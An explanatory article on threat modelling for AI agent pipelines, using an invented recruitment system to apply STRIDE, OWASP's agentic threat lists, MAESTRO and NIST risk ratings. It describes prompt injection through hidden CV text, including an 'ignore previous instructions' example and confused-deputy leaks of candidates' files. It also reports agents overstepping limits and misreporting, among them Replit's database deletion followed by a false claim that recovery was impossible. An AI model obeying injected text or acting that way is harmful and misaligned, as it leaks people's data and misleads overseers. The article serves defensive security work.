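# Threat modelling for AI agent pipelines that process untrusted content

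## The basic ideas of threat modelling and prompt injection

Threat modelling means listing what could go wrong with a system, deciding what to do about each item, and recording which risks remain. Microsoft first wrote down a method for it in 1999, for operating systems and office software. Security teams now apply it to AI agents, which are language models that plan steps and call tools, such as search, email or payment, to carry out a task. Several agents that pass work to one another, together with their tools and data stores, form a pipeline. Many pipelines read untrusted content, meaning any text, image or data that someone outside the operator's control could have written or changed. An outsider can write instructions into an email or a document, and the agent that reads it may carry them out.

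The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes security guidance for federal agencies, which private firms also use. Its glossary defines threat modelling as a form of risk assessment that models both the attack and the defence of a system or a piece of data.

### Four questions

Adam Shostack, who ran threat modelling for Microsoft's development process, organises threat modelling around four questions. *Understanding The Four-Question Framework for Threat Modeling* (Shostack, 2024) explains their wording. The first is "What are we working on?", which a team usually answers with a sketch of the system. Shostack avoids the word "building" because it draws people into analysing the whole product, including finished parts that are hard to change.

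The second question is "What can go wrong?" Asking for "threats" instead tends to start an argument about what counts as one, and it excludes managers who know what would hurt the business but lack the vocabulary. The third question is "What are we going to do about it?" A team can mitigate a risk, eliminate it, transfer it to someone else or accept it. Asking only how to fix each problem would rule out acceptance, which matters a good deal for agents because some of their weaknesses have no complete fix. The last question, "Did we do a good job?", began as a mechanical check of whether there was a diagram and whether anyone had filed the bugs. It grew to cover whether the exercise was worth the time.

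### The terms of risk, on one example

*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, describes a recruitment system that instructs a language model to score whether a CV meets the firm's requirements, then gives it each candidate's CV. One candidate has hidden an instruction in the file for the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the CV for interview.

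The definitions below follow NIST's *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments* (2012), except that of an asset, which comes from the glossary that NIST keeps.

- An asset is anything of value to the organisation or its stakeholders, including intangible things such as data and reputation. Here the assets are a trustworthy shortlist and the candidates' personal details.
- A threat is an event or circumstance that could do harm through an information system. Here it is the hidden line putting an unqualified candidate on the shortlist. The candidate is the threat source. Threat sources need not be hostile: human error and equipment failure also count.
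- A vulnerability is a weakness that a threat source could exploit. The model reads the CV in the same prompt as the recruiter's instruction.
- Likelihood combines two estimates: the chance that someone starts the attack within a stated period, and the chance that the attack then causes harm. For a hostile source the first depends on intent, capability and targeting. A job applicant has an obvious motive and needs almost no skill.
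- Impact is the size of the harm, in this case a wasted interview and perhaps a better candidate turned away.
- Risk is a function of likelihood and impact together.

A change to the system can alter the impact of an attack, or the chance that it causes harm, without altering the vulnerability. If the firm lets the same model send email from the recruitment mailbox, the vulnerability stays the same and the candidate's trick is no harder, but the impact now includes the leak of other people's applications. If a recruiter instead reads every CV the model approves, the vulnerability is still the same, but an attempt is less likely to end in harm.

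Shostack noted in *Experiences Threat Modeling at Microsoft* (2008) that people use "threat" to mean both the attacker and what might go wrong. Here it means only what might go wrong.

### Diagrams, trust boundaries and STRIDE

Microsoft's teams answered the first question with a data flow diagram, which has four kinds of element. External entities are people and systems outside the team's control, processes are running code, data stores hold information at rest, and data flows are the arrows between the others. Microsoft added the trust boundary, a dotted line between parts of the system that operate at different levels of privilege. A typical diagram had between 10 and 150 elements, and Shostack reports that its complexity depended mostly on the trust boundaries and the detail needed to show what happens as things cross them. He says this kind of diagram was a practical choice because a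 great many attacks on software involve data moving through the system.

The recruitment system could grow into a pipeline with two agents. A screening agent reads the CVs and writes summaries. A scheduling agent reads the summaries and books interviews using the firm's calendar and mailbox. On the diagram, the candidate is an external entity, each agent is a process, and the folder of applications is a data store. One trust boundary crosses the arrow from the candidate to the folder. Another belongs between the two agents, because the scheduling agent can do things that the screening agent cannot.

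Microsoft used a checklist to answer the question of what can go wrong. *The threats to our products* (Kohnfelder and Garg, 1999) sorted threats into six categories whose initials spell STRIDE, and *STRIDE chart* (Shostack, 2007) paired each category with the security property it violates. The right-hand column applies the categories to the recruitment pipeline.

| Threat | Property violated | In the recruitment pipeline |
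|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Authentication | A candidate sends a message that appears to come from the head of recruitment |
| Tampering | Integrity | Hidden text in a CV changes the score that the screening agent records |
| Repudiation | Non-repudiation | A recruiter denies approving an interview, and no log settles the matter |
| Information disclosure | Confidentiality | The scheduling agent emails one candidate's file to another |
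| Denial of service | Availability | An enormous CV ties up the screening agent |
| Elevation of privilege | Authorisation | A candidate, who may only submit a CV, gets mail sent from the firm's account |

Microsoft had earlier asked its engineers to brainstorm, and found that they did much better with some structure. In the later version of the method, "STRIDE per element", engineers go through the diagram one element at a time and consider only the threats that tend to affect that type of element. For a data store that holds logs, for example, they consider repudiation and attempts to delete the records.

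People disagree about how well the checklist suits agents. Huang (2025), in *Agentic AI Threat Modeling Framework*, published by the Cloud Security Alliance, calls STRIDE a good starting point that needs heavy additions, since it has no categories for attacks on machine learning and does not explicitly consider interactions between several agents. The criticism is fair for the causes of attacks, but the old categories still describe the consequences fairly well. Kohnfelder and Garg listed "running untrusted data as native code in a trusted process" under elevation of privilege, which is close to what the hidden line in the CV achieves. They also warned about administrators who open documents from untrusted sources while logged in with full rights, and thought that software alone could not completely solve that problem. An agent with access to a mailbox and a folder of strangers' CVs is in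 much the same position.

### Instructions and data in one stream

The method has a harder problem with its data flow diagrams. A trust boundary on these diagrams falls between two elements, so an engineer can place a check on the arrow that crosses it. This can work well for databases. In SQL injection, an attacker types database commands into a web form, and a careless program passes them to the database as part of its own query. Parameterised queries prevent this by sending the command and the user's text separately, so the database engine never interprets the text as a command.

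A language model has no such separation. The software around it joins the recruiter's instruction and the candidate's CV into one sequence of tokens (word fragments), and the model predicts the next token from everything that came before. David C writes that inside the model there is only ever "next token". *LLM agents security duality*, a 2026 survey, calls the failure to keep instructions apart from content "instruction boundary collapse" and attributes it to combining sources with different levels of trust in one context.

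So the trust boundary runs through the model's own input, between the operator's words and the outsider's. *Silent Egress* (2026) places the boundary at the context composer, the software that combines the system's instructions, the user's request and outside material such as search results into a single text. *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* (2026) draws its first boundary at nearly the same point and asks whether the text is safe to place among trusted instructions. Ordinary checks do little to answer that question. As Shostack observed of conventional software, data that passes a check is trustworthy only for the purpose of that check. A scanner can establish that a CV is a valid PDF without malware, but not whether its sentences should steer the model.

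Developers try to restore the distinction by training models to prioritise the operator's instructions, marking outside text as data, or running detectors over it. David C objects that all of these methods impose the distinction on a technology that does not inherently make it, and he thinks it quite possible that nobody will ever mitigate prompt injection as fully as SQL injection. He argues from how the models work, so finding out how often an attack gets through a particular defence still requires testing.

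Other boundaries in the system are easier to guard. *Clawed and Dangerous* (2026) identifies seven in an agent system, including those between the agent's plan and its execution and between the agent and its tools. When an agent requests to send an email, ordinary code can inspect the recipient and attachment before the email is sent. Persistent memory adds a boundary in time, since an agent may store text during one task and retrieve it during another, when nobody remembers where it came from.

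### Direct and indirect prompt injection

The term "prompt injection" dates from 2022. In direct prompt injection, the attacker talks to the model and types instructions meant to override the developer's, for instance to get past a content restriction or make the model reveal its hidden instructions. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker doesn't interact with the system but puts instructions in content that an agent will later read, and the agent follows them as if its operator had given them.

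Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) introduced indirect prompt injection in *Not what you've signed up for* and demonstrated it against Bing's GPT-4 chatbot and applications they built themselves. When the chatbot was open in the browser's sidebar, text on a web page could affect the model even though the human reader could not see it. They also described attacks that arrive by email, attacks hidden in images, and two-stage attacks, in which a short planted instruction makes the model fetch a longer one from elsewhere. These attacks need little technical skill compared with earlier attacks on machine learning, and they usually harm someone other than the person who wrote the text.

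One of their cases falls between direct and indirect prompt injection. A user copies a passage from a website and pastes it into a chatbot, unaware that it contains an instruction. The user entered the text, but an outsider wrote it. For a threat model, it is more useful to ask who wrote the text than who entered it, because the text reflects the writer's intentions.

*GreyZone* (2026) defines the attack as an instruction from content that has no authority to issue it. This explains why filtering for suspicious phrases is awkward. "Approve this CV for interview" is a legitimate instruction when it comes from the recruiter but an attack when it appears inside the CV.

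### The confused deputy

Computer security called this kind of misdirected authority the confused deputy problem long before language models. *The Confused Deputy* tells a story, which Hardy calls nearly true, from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Users ran a compiler and could name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also kept usage statistics in its home directory, so the operators had given it permission to write files there. The billing records were in the same directory. A user learned the billing file's name and gave it to the compiler as the destination for the debugging output. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the billing information was lost.

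No single check had failed. The user could not have written to the billing file himself, and the compiler was allowed to write in its own directory. Hardy attributes the fault to the compiler's inability to separate its two sources of authority, the user who invoked it and its own licence. Teaching the compiler to refuse certain file names would not have helped for long, since the directory held other sensitive files and some people had good reason to write there. His remedy was the capability, a token that both identifies a file and grants permission to use it. The user would have had to give the compiler a capability for the billing file, which he did not have.

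A confused deputy is a component with legitimate authority that is tricked by a less privileged party into using that authority on the party's behalf. The recruitment pipeline can reproduce this pattern closely. A hostile CV contains a sentence stating that the head of recruitment wants the other applicants' files sent to a certain address. The screening agent has no mailbox, so it cannot send the files itself, but it includes the request in its summary of the CV. The scheduling agent receives the summary from another part of the firm's own system, treats the request as genuine and sends the files. The mail server accepts the email because the login is valid. The candidate corresponds to the user in Hardy's example, and the mailbox corresponds to the compiler's licence.

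*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes a similar case involving an invoice inbox. A user asks an agent to summarise invoices, a message in the inbox asks for a payment, and the agent forwards the request to a finance agent without indicating that its own task was read-only. The payment tool then receives a valid credential and makes the payment. The paper lists three differences from Hardy's case: the deputy's decision is probabilistic and depends on the wording of its prompt; authority is spread over a chain of people, agents and services; and the hostile request arrives as ordinary content instead of an explicit call to the system.

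Summarising makes the deception easier because it can remove the origin of a claim. Safin, Zisad and colleagues (2026), in *Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines*, built a pipeline in which a Supervisor routes each task to a Researcher, a Validator and an Executor in turn. In one of their attacks, the Researcher retrieves a document containing a forged approval, and the Validator has to judge the resulting summary without being told its source. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) notes that the failure depends on the receiving agent treating the upstream request as authorised. The requesting agent need not be malicious. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (2026) describes how text planted in search results can lead an honest search agent to ask a smart-lock agent to open the front door.

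Some authors define the term more narrowly, and the difference has practical consequences. In *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026), with $R$ as the set of permitted pairs of user or agent and resource, a confused deputy occurs when

$$(s_{user}, s_{target}) \notin R \quad \text{but} \quad (s_{agent}, s_{target}) \in R.$$

The example is an employee who asks an agent for everyone's salaries, which the agent is allowed to read and the employee is not. In the invoice inbox case, if the user is a finance manager who is allowed to make payments, the first condition isn't met. By this definition there is then no confused deputy, and a control that compares each action with the user's permissions would allow the payment. The email's author is the one who lacks permission, but the formula doesn't include them. To stop the payment, a control has to check what the manager asked for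 or where the request came from.

Hardy's compiler could be repaired, but David C calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy". The recommendation is to use ordinary, deterministic code to limit what the model can do, on the assumption that some attacks will succeed. The risk left once the chosen controls are in place is called residual risk, and somebody has to decide whether the organisation can accept it.

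### Lists of threats and procedures for rating them

Teams that threat-model agents draw on guidance from the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation, and from NIST. OWASP publishes lists of threats, and NIST publishes a procedure for rating risks and choosing controls, which is its word for mitigations. According to *ATrust* (2026), OWASP's 2026 guidance identifies indirect prompt injection as the top security threat to agents. The recruitment firm could learn from an OWASP list to look for hidden instructions in CVs, but not how much the problem matters in a pipeline with one mailbox and a human recruiter at the end. To follow NIST's procedure, the firm would have to estimate this, but only for threats that somebody had already written down.

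Van hamme, Vissers and colleagues (2026) also argue in *MATRA* that the lists mainly describe classes of problem and don't give companies a systematic way to trace them through a deployed system. Their method combines an adapted version of NIST's risk assessment with attack techniques drawn from catalogues, including OWASP's.

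## OWASP's threat lists and its guide to multi-agent systems

Most of OWASP's guidance on agents is based on one taxonomy, *Agentic AI – Threats and Mitigations*, published in February 2025. OWASP's *Multi-Agentic system Threat Modeling Guide v1.0* (2025), published in April, applies the taxonomy to systems in which several agents coordinate. In December, OWASP published a shorter list, the Top 10 for Agentic Applications, as a starting point for teams that don't want to read everything else (OWASP, 2025). In their post announcing it, *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario also released version 1.1 of the taxonomy, revised to match the list.

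An older series covers large language models (LLMs) in general. Its third Top 10 for LLM Applications came out in August 2026, and Help Net Security's *OWASP 2026 LLM Top 10* (2026) quotes the list's leaders on how the two series differ. The LLM list covers a model used as a component of an application. The agentic list applies once the model has tools to call, memory between sessions and downstream effects. In the recruitment pipeline, a screening model that only returns a score would fall under the LLM list, while the scheduling agent, with its calendar and mailbox, falls under the agentic one, so a team modelling the whole pipeline needs both.

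These documents help with Shostack's second question, what can go wrong. OWASP's *Securing Agentic Applications V2*, published on 10 November 2026, helps with the third, what to do about it. It is a guide for builders and defenders that covers architecture, identity and access, runtime protection, the supply chain and testing, for both single agents and multi-agent systems.

The codes on the lists change between editions, so a threat register should give the year with each code. The register is the table that lists each threat with its path, rating, mitigation, owner and remaining risk. According to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), LLM03 now stands for excessive agency, meaning that a system has more power to act than it should. In 2025 it stood for supply chain risks. System Prompt Leakage moved from LLM07 to LLM08 and became Hidden Context Exposure, which also covers tool descriptions,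 retrieved policy text and anything else in the model's context that the user doesn't see.

### The ten agentic categories

The category names in this table come from Sotiropoulos and colleagues, and the descriptions follow the definitions in Sotiropoulos's presentation *Agentic Security* (2026). The examples are invented and use the recruitment pipeline, with a few features added to fit some categories.

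| Category | What goes wrong | In the recruitment pipeline |
|---|---|---|
| ASI01 Agent Goal Hijack | Planted text replaces the agent's objective | A hidden line in a CV makes the screening agent promote the candidate instead of assessing the CV |
| ASI02 Tool Misuse | The agent uses a permitted tool in a harmful way | A candidate's email asks for "old entries" to be cleared, and the scheduling agent deletes other people's interviews |
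| ASI03 Identity and Privilege Abuse | The agent acts with authority it should not have | The mailbox login ends up in text that the screening agent can read, and a CV gets the agent to use it |
| ASI04 Agentic Supply Chain Vulnerabilities | A tool, prompt or outside agent that the pipeline loads is malicious | A free CV-parsing tool adds instructions of its own to the text it extracts |
| ASI05 Unexpected Code Execution | The agent writes or runs unsafe code | A candidate's portfolio page tells the agent to run a script to see the work samples |
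| ASI06 Memory and Context Poisoning | False information stored now steers later tasks | A CV plants a note that graduates of one college need no screening |
| ASI07 Insecure Inter-Agent Communication | Agents accept forged, altered or replayed messages | An intruder posts a fake summary, and the scheduling agent takes it for the screening agent's work |
| ASI08 Cascading Failures | One error spreads from agent to agent and grows | The screening agent misreads a job requirement, and the scheduling agent sends out 300 rejections |
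| ASI09 Human-Agent Trust Exploitation | A person approves something harmful because the agent sounds sure | A recruiter makes an offer because the summary reads "references verified", a phrase copied from the CV |
| ASI10 Rogue Agents | The agent departs from its purpose and acts on its own | The scheduling agent deletes the applications folder to tidy up, then reports that nothing has changed |

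The evidence for the ten categories was uneven when the list came out. Sotiropoulos and colleagues write that these are not theoretical risks, and they attach a named incident to six of the categories, including an attack on Microsoft's Copilot for goal hijack and the loss of a database at Replit for rogue agents. They name none for ASI03, ASI07, ASI08 or ASI09. Two of those four, forged messages between agents and cascading failures, are the categories that most depend on having several agents. Sotiropoulos illustrates the first with an attacker who registers a fake agent under a copied description, and the second with a detection agent whose false alarm sets off a chain of automatic shutdowns. Both scenarios are plausible, but the list had less evidence for these two risks, which matters to a team building a multi-agent pipeline.

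More evidence has arrived since. Help Net Security's *Prompt injection still drives most agentic AI security failures in production* compares the first edition of OWASP's survey, *State of Agentic AI Security and Governance*, with version 2.01, from June 2026. The first edition described plausible threats, while the second collects published vulnerabilities, vendors' advisories and breach reports for nearly every category. Much of this material concerns coding agents, which make up 28 of the 53 agent projects that OWASP tracks. The workflow automation platform n8n has the most security advisories, with 57, followed by Claude Code with 22. Many researchers look for flaws in these widely used products, whereas a recruitment firm's private pipeline has no public page of advisories, so the counts are a poor guide to how often pipelines like it go wrong.

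### One attack under several headings

In its June report, OWASP maps prompt injection to six of its ten agentic categories. This is a useful finding about prompt injection, but it is also a problem with the list, since the six categories can't be separate threats if one technique accounts for all of them.

Sotiropoulos's example for ASI09 shows the overlap. An assistant tells a finance operator that a supplier payment is safe because it has verified the policy requirements, and the operator approves the payment, which is fraudulent. The verification went wrong because of a poisoned entry in the assistant's memory, so the attack began as ASI06 and ended as ASI09. Six may be too low a count, since Sotiropoulos mentions injected or poisoned content as a possible cause under at least seven headings: goal hijack, tool misuse, code execution, memory poisoning, cascading failures, trust exploitation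 and rogue agents.

Some of the ten categories describe how an attacker gets in, such as through a malicious tool, and others describe what the agent then does, such as misusing its mailbox. None describes only the resulting harm, such as other candidates' files reaching a stranger's inbox. A team that writes one register entry per category will therefore enter the same hostile CV several times, with a separate likelihood each time, and may count one filter as the defence for all of those entries. It could also fill all ten rows without stating what the firm could lose.

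The 2026 LLM list partly remedies this with a diagram that, according to DCOD's *OWASP Top 10 LLM 2026* (2026), arranges the entries in three rings. The outer ring holds the entry points: prompt injection, the supply chain, and data or model poisoning. The middle ring holds weaknesses that carry an attack further: hidden context exposure, weaknesses in the vector stores used for retrieval, poor output handling, and excessive agency. The centre holds the impacts: disclosure of sensitive information, runaway resource consumption, and misinformation.

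The rings, read from the outside in, describe an attack from start to finish in one sentence. For the recruitment pipeline, that sentence might be "A hidden instruction in a CV (entry) reaches a scheduling agent with access to the mailbox (excessive agency), which emails out other candidates' files (disclosure)." This becomes one register entry with one likelihood and one impact, and the team can still tag it ASI01, ASI02 and ASI03 so that colleagues can find it.

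The rings work well for attacks but less well for mistakes such as misinformation, which doesn't fit neatly in the centre. A wrong answer is the final harm when it misleads a person who reads it. In a pipeline, it can also lead to later harm because the next agent acts on it. When the screening agent misreads a job requirement, the misreading is misinformation and the harm is the 300 rejections that follow.

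### MAESTRO's seven layers

The April 2025 guide starts from the system's architecture. Alongside the taxonomy, OWASP uses MAESTRO (Multi-Agent Environment, Security, Threat, Risk and Outcome), Huang's framework from earlier that year. MAESTRO divides an agent system into seven layers. The team lists the threats to each layer, then looks for threats that cross layers. The guide includes case studies that apply this method to existing agent systems. The recruitment pipeline is small enough to show the procedure in full.

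| Layer | In the recruitment pipeline | A threat within the layer |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Foundation models | The language model that reads the CVs | The model follows an instruction in a CV |
| 2. Data operations | The folder of applications and the notes on past candidates | A candidate's text ends up among the stored notes |
| 3. Agent frameworks | The software that turns the model's output into tool calls and passes summaries on | The summary arrives without any mark of who wrote its contents |
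| 4. Deployment and infrastructure | The servers, the network and the stored mailbox login | An intruder steals the login |
| 5. Evaluation and observability | Logs, monitoring and tests | The log shows which email went out but not which CV prompted it |
| 6. Security and compliance | Access rules and data protection duties, which apply to all the other layers | The rules let the scheduling agent open every application |
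| 7. Agent ecosystem | Candidates, recruiters and outside agents, such as one run by a job board | A false agent poses as the job board's |

If a different person checks each layer, each of them could reasonably approve it. The data operations reviewer notes that the folder accepts files from strangers, as it is meant to. The model specialist reports that the model may follow instructions in a CV, a known weakness, but adds that the screening agent has no mailbox and can't do much harm. The framework passes summaries along as designed. The mailbox login is well protected, and the logs record every message.

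The search across layers instead follows one hostile CV, and would find the confused deputy attack on the scheduling agent. The CV enters at layer 2, the model at layer 1 copies its request into the summary, and the framework at layer 3 drops the record of where the request came from. The access rules at layer 6 and the valid login at layer 4 let the email out, and at layer 5 the email looks like an ordinary message. The leak depends on a well-known weakness in the model, while the other five layers involved behave as designed or permitted.

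Huang names several kinds of threat to look for, including supply chain attacks, movement from one compromised part to the next, and the spread of a wrong goal between agents. The June report describes a real supply chain attack. In March 2026, an automated attacker stole a publishing credential through a security tool that another company ran in its build process, and used it to release backdoored versions of LiteLLM, a package that dozens of agent frameworks use to reach their language models. People downloaded the package nearly 47,000 times in the three hours that a poisoned version was available. A firm that examined only its own agent framework would have had no reason to look at another company's build process.

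The layers don't separate trusted content from untrusted content. They sort a system by type of component, so a stranger's CV and the firm's own hiring policy both belong to layer 2 because both are data. A data flow diagram uses a trust boundary to show that one was written outside the firm and the other inside it. The two methods work better together. The diagram shows where outside text enters and travels, and the team can use the layers to check for parts that people tend to leave off the diagram, such as the logs.

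### Whether STRIDE needs replacing

Huang built MAESTRO partly because he found STRIDE too limited for agents, but others would keep STRIDE. Thoughtworks' *Securing AI-native systems beyond human-in-the-loop controls* recommends using it with MAESTRO and MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of techniques that attackers use against AI systems. ASTRIDE, an automated threat modelling platform from December 2025, keeps STRIDE's six categories and adds an A for attacks specific to AI agents, including prompt injection, unsafe tool calls and subversion of the agent's reasoning. It uses image-reading models trained to find threats in a diagram of the system, and a separate reasoning model combines their results.

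One way to judge the dispute is to check whether plain STRIDE has a place for each of OWASP's ten categories. Seven fit fairly easily. A forged message between agents is spoofing. Poisoned memory is tampering, and so is a malicious tool, although the tampering happens before the tool arrives. Goal hijack, tool misuse, privilege abuse and unexpected code execution can all let an outsider cause actions he has no right to take, which is elevation of privilege.

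Cascading failures, misplaced trust and rogue agents fit STRIDE badly, because its categories describe what an adversary achieves against a system and these three can happen without an adversary. In 2025 Replit's coding assistant deleted a production database despite instructions to change nothing, then falsely reported that nobody could restore the data. No attacker was involved. In the June report OWASP uses the case to argue that safety and security teams should work together, because the permissions that let the assistant do this by accident would also let an attacker do it through prompt injection. That argument gives STRIDE some support, since a team that had asked what an attacker could do with the assistant's permissions would have found the same weakness and might have removed it, though to prevent an attack rather than an accident.

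Relying on that would be unwise, and a few extra questions cover the gap more directly. For every agent on the diagram, the team can ask what happens if the agent follows instructions in the text it was only supposed to read, and what happens if its answer is wrong. Where a person approves the agent's actions, the team can also ask what happens if that person stops checking. Thoughtworks points out that a reviewer who can read ten outputs a day closely will approve whatever arrives when there are 100,000.

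ASTRIDE's extra letter partly helps with this, since a team using it has to consider prompt injection. But it also brings back the overlap in OWASP's list, because a hidden instruction that leads to a leak belongs under A for its cause and under information disclosure for its result. The new category's name also refers to attacks, which steers the team away from mistakes an agent makes without being attacked.

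On this evidence, STRIDE needs only a few more questions to cover agents, so the claim that it fails for them is too strong. The diagram needs a bigger change than the checklist does. Because the trust boundary runs through the model's own input, an arrow labelled "summary" should also show who could have written any part of the content it carries.

### Ranking by votes or by incidents

Until 2026, practitioners' votes alone set the order of the ten items on OWASP's LLM list, an order that looks like advice on what to fix first. For the third edition, OWASP also gathered records of 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and a database of AI harms. Steve Wilson, who founded the list, told ReversingLabs that the project built classifiers to read the records and that 6,639 had enough detail to sort. The vote then counted for three quarters of the ranking and the incidents for one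 quarter.

Practitioners ranked prompt injection first, although on incidents alone it would not have made the top ten. OWASP kept it first. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* quotes OWASP's explanation that "teams fight injection hard, so fewer clean exploits reach a public database", which OWASP calls a defence effect.

The weights make the result a little surprising. Suppose that OWASP had simply averaged the ranks. Prompt injection, first in the vote and at best eleventh by incidents, would have scored

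$$0.75 \times 1 + 0.25 \times 11 = 3.5.$$

The vote and the incidents agreed on sensitive information disclosure. If it came second on both, it would have scored 2 and taken first place. Judgement therefore decided the top place, either because the voters put injection far ahead of everything else, by a margin that ranks don't show, or because the project's leaders made a separate allowance for the defence effect.

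That may well be the right outcome, but the defence effect is only one way to explain the numbers. The count of recorded incidents depends on three things:

$$N = A \times s \times r$$

Here $A$ is the number of attempts, $s$ is the share that succeed, and $r$ is the share of successes that end up in a public database labelled as prompt injection. OWASP's explanation is that $s$ is low because defenders work hard, but $r$ could be low too. A firm that discovers its agent has emailed a file to a stranger may not tell anyone outside the firm. If it does report the leak, the record may describe the lost data but include little about the sentence that caused the leak. A classifier could then reasonably file the record under sensitive information disclosure or excessive agency.

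OWASP's June report gives some support to this second explanation. It links most of the agent incidents to prompt injection, yet in the LLM list two months later, prompt injection had too few incidents to make the top ten. We would expect this difference if the June report traced incidents back to the technique behind them and the August count sorted them by what went wrong. The difference alone doesn't prove this, because the two documents draw on different collections of incidents and agents are more exposed than other applications.

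Wilson's own remarks are also hard to reconcile with a low $s$. He told ReversingLabs that attackers are improving their injection techniques faster than models are learning to detect them. Defences outside the model could still be keeping the count down by limiting what the model can do after an injection succeeds. If Wilson is right, filters that stop the injection itself are a less likely explanation.

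A team's choice of defences depends on which explanation is correct. If $s$ is low, the present defences work and are worth paying for. If $r$ is low, injections succeed more often than anyone has recorded, and a clean incident history is weak evidence that a filter works. A team can't tell which explanation is correct from the public record, because it contains no count of attempts. The team can learn more about its own pipeline by logging the instructions it finds in incoming documents and checking what its agents did with them.

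Misinformation showed the opposite pattern. It ranked near the bottom in the vote but near the top by incidents, and it rose from ninth to seventh on the list. Advait Patel, a security engineer whom ReversingLabs interviewed, points out that the vote measures what practitioners worry about, while the incidents measure what has done harm. OWASP should have given the incidents more weight here. The defence effect doesn't justify the voters' low ranking, because people have underrated a risk if they neglect it and it keeps causing harm. An agent that misreads honest CVs may well cost the recruitment firm more over a year than the occasional dishonest applicant.

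Neither ranking can settle the order of threats for a particular pipeline, because the vote and the incident record both average over very different systems. Prompt injection should rank high where strangers write the input and stand to gain from the result, as job applicants do. It matters far less for a model that reads only the firm's own price list.

OWASP's main recommendation in the 2026 list doesn't depend on the order. Teams should assume that the model will be fooled and build the system so that nothing important breaks when it is. Larry Maccherone, founder of the software company Lumenize, agrees in principle but expects the industry to respond with ever more gates and approval steps. He told ReversingLabs that nobody can approve in advance behaviour that an agent generates afresh on every run, and that agents need better feedback and enough freedom to repair their own faults. This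 is reasonable advice for mistakes that can be undone, such as a wrongly booked interview, which the firm can move the next morning and the agent can learn from. But the firm can't get other candidates' files back once the scheduling agent has emailed them to a stranger, so a check has to come before the email goes out.

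## NIST's risk assessment and security controls, applied to agents

A firm can rank the threats to its own pipeline by following NIST's *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments* (SP 800-30). For the steps that follow, NIST's SP 800-39 sets out the possible responses to a risk, SP 800-53 catalogues controls, and SP 800-37 explains how a named official decides whether a system may run. All four publications predate agents built on language models.

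### Threat sources, events and weaknesses

Before rating anything, the team records the assessment's purpose, scope, assumptions, information sources and rule for combining ratings. The recruitment firm might cover both agents, the applications folder and the mailbox over the next twelve months, and assume that an applicant can put any text in a CV. NIST lists the six assessment tasks in order but expects teams to move back and forth between them.

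The team begins by listing threat sources. It rates hostile ones on capability, intent and targeting, and accidental ones on how far their effects could spread. The firm's list might include applicants who want an interview, criminals who want personal data, a recruiter who sets a permission wrongly, and the screening agent's own misreadings. NIST's categories include failures of the organisation's own software, so the method covers mistakes like these misreadings, which STRIDE handles badly.

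The next step is to identify threat events, which are the things those sources could cause. NIST grades each event by the evidence for it. An event is "confirmed" if the organisation has seen it, "expected" if its peers or partners have, "anticipated" if a trusted source has reported it, "predicted" if a trusted source has only forecast it, and "possible" if the source is only somewhat credible. These grades are a good way to record the uneven evidence behind OWASP's agentic list. When the list came out, goal hijack would have counted as anticipated because it had a named incident, while forged messages between agents would have counted as predicted because they had none. NIST lets an organisation set its own cut-off, and one with a high tolerance for risk may ignore events that nobody has reported yet. This would be a poor choice for a multi-agent pipeline, because few have run long enough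 to produce reports.

NIST also recommends joining events into a threat scenario, a sequence that ends in harm, because an attacker may be able to reach one weakness only after exploiting another. In the leak of candidates' files, the request in the CV can't reach the mailbox until the screening agent copies it into its summary. A team that pairs each threat with a single vulnerability, a practice NIST discourages, could miss this connection.

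The third task covers vulnerabilities and what NIST calls predisposing conditions. The severity of a vulnerability depends partly on how far it has been remedied. The team can rate one "very low" only if a control against it is fully in place, assessed and effective. No such control exists for a language model's inability to keep instructions apart from data. The top rating includes vulnerabilities with no known remedy, though a filter that catches some attacks might justify "moderate". The firm will therefore have to lower the risk mainly by changing the system around the model.

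A predisposing condition is a feature of a system's surroundings that raises or lowers the chance that a threat event, once it starts, does harm. NIST's examples are a building's location in a hurricane region, which raises the chance, and a computer's lack of a network connection, which lowers it. Similarly, in an agent pipeline, an inbox that accepts files from anyone raises the chance of harm, and a screening agent's lack of a mailbox lowers it.

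### Rating likelihood, impact and risk

The remaining tasks are to rate likelihood, impact and risk, all on the same five levels. The table shortens NIST's descriptions.

| Rating | Score | An attacker will try | A mistake or accident will occur | Impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very high | 96–100 | Almost certain | More than 100 times a year | Several severe or catastrophic effects |
| High | 80–95 | Highly likely | 10 to 100 times a year | A severe or catastrophic effect |
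| Moderate | 21–79 | Somewhat likely | 1 to 10 times a year | A serious effect |
| Low | 5–20 | Unlikely | Less than once a year, more than once in ten years | A limited effect |
| Very low | 0–4 | Highly unlikely | Less than once in ten years | A negligible effect |

The likelihood scores are judgements drawn from evidence and experience, and NIST warns against reading them as probabilities in the strict sense. A second likelihood rating, on the same levels, covers the chance that an event does harm once it has started. The team then looks up the overall likelihood:

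| Chance that it starts | Harm very high | Harm high | Harm moderate | Harm low | Harm very low |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very high | Very high | Very high | High | Moderate | Low |
| High | Very high | High | Moderate | Moderate | Low |
| Moderate | High | Moderate | Moderate | Low | Low |
| Low | Moderate | Moderate | Low | Low | Very low |
| Very low | Low | Low | Low | Very low | Very low |

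The column headings here refer to the chance of harm and not to its size. The size enters in the next table, where the team combines overall likelihood with impact to get the risk:

| Overall likelihood | Impact very high | Impact high | Impact moderate | Impact low | Impact very low |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High or very high | Very high | High | Moderate | Low | Very low |
| Moderate | High | Moderate | Moderate | Low | Very low |
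| Low | Moderate | Low | Low | Low | Very low |
| Very low | Low | Low | Very low | Very low | Very low |

Suppose the firm rates two attacks, with ratings invented for illustration. In the first, a hidden line in a CV gets an unqualified candidate an interview. With thousands of applicants, somebody is almost certain to try this, and the team rates the chance of success as moderate, so the overall likelihood is high. The impact, a wasted interview, is low, so the risk is low.

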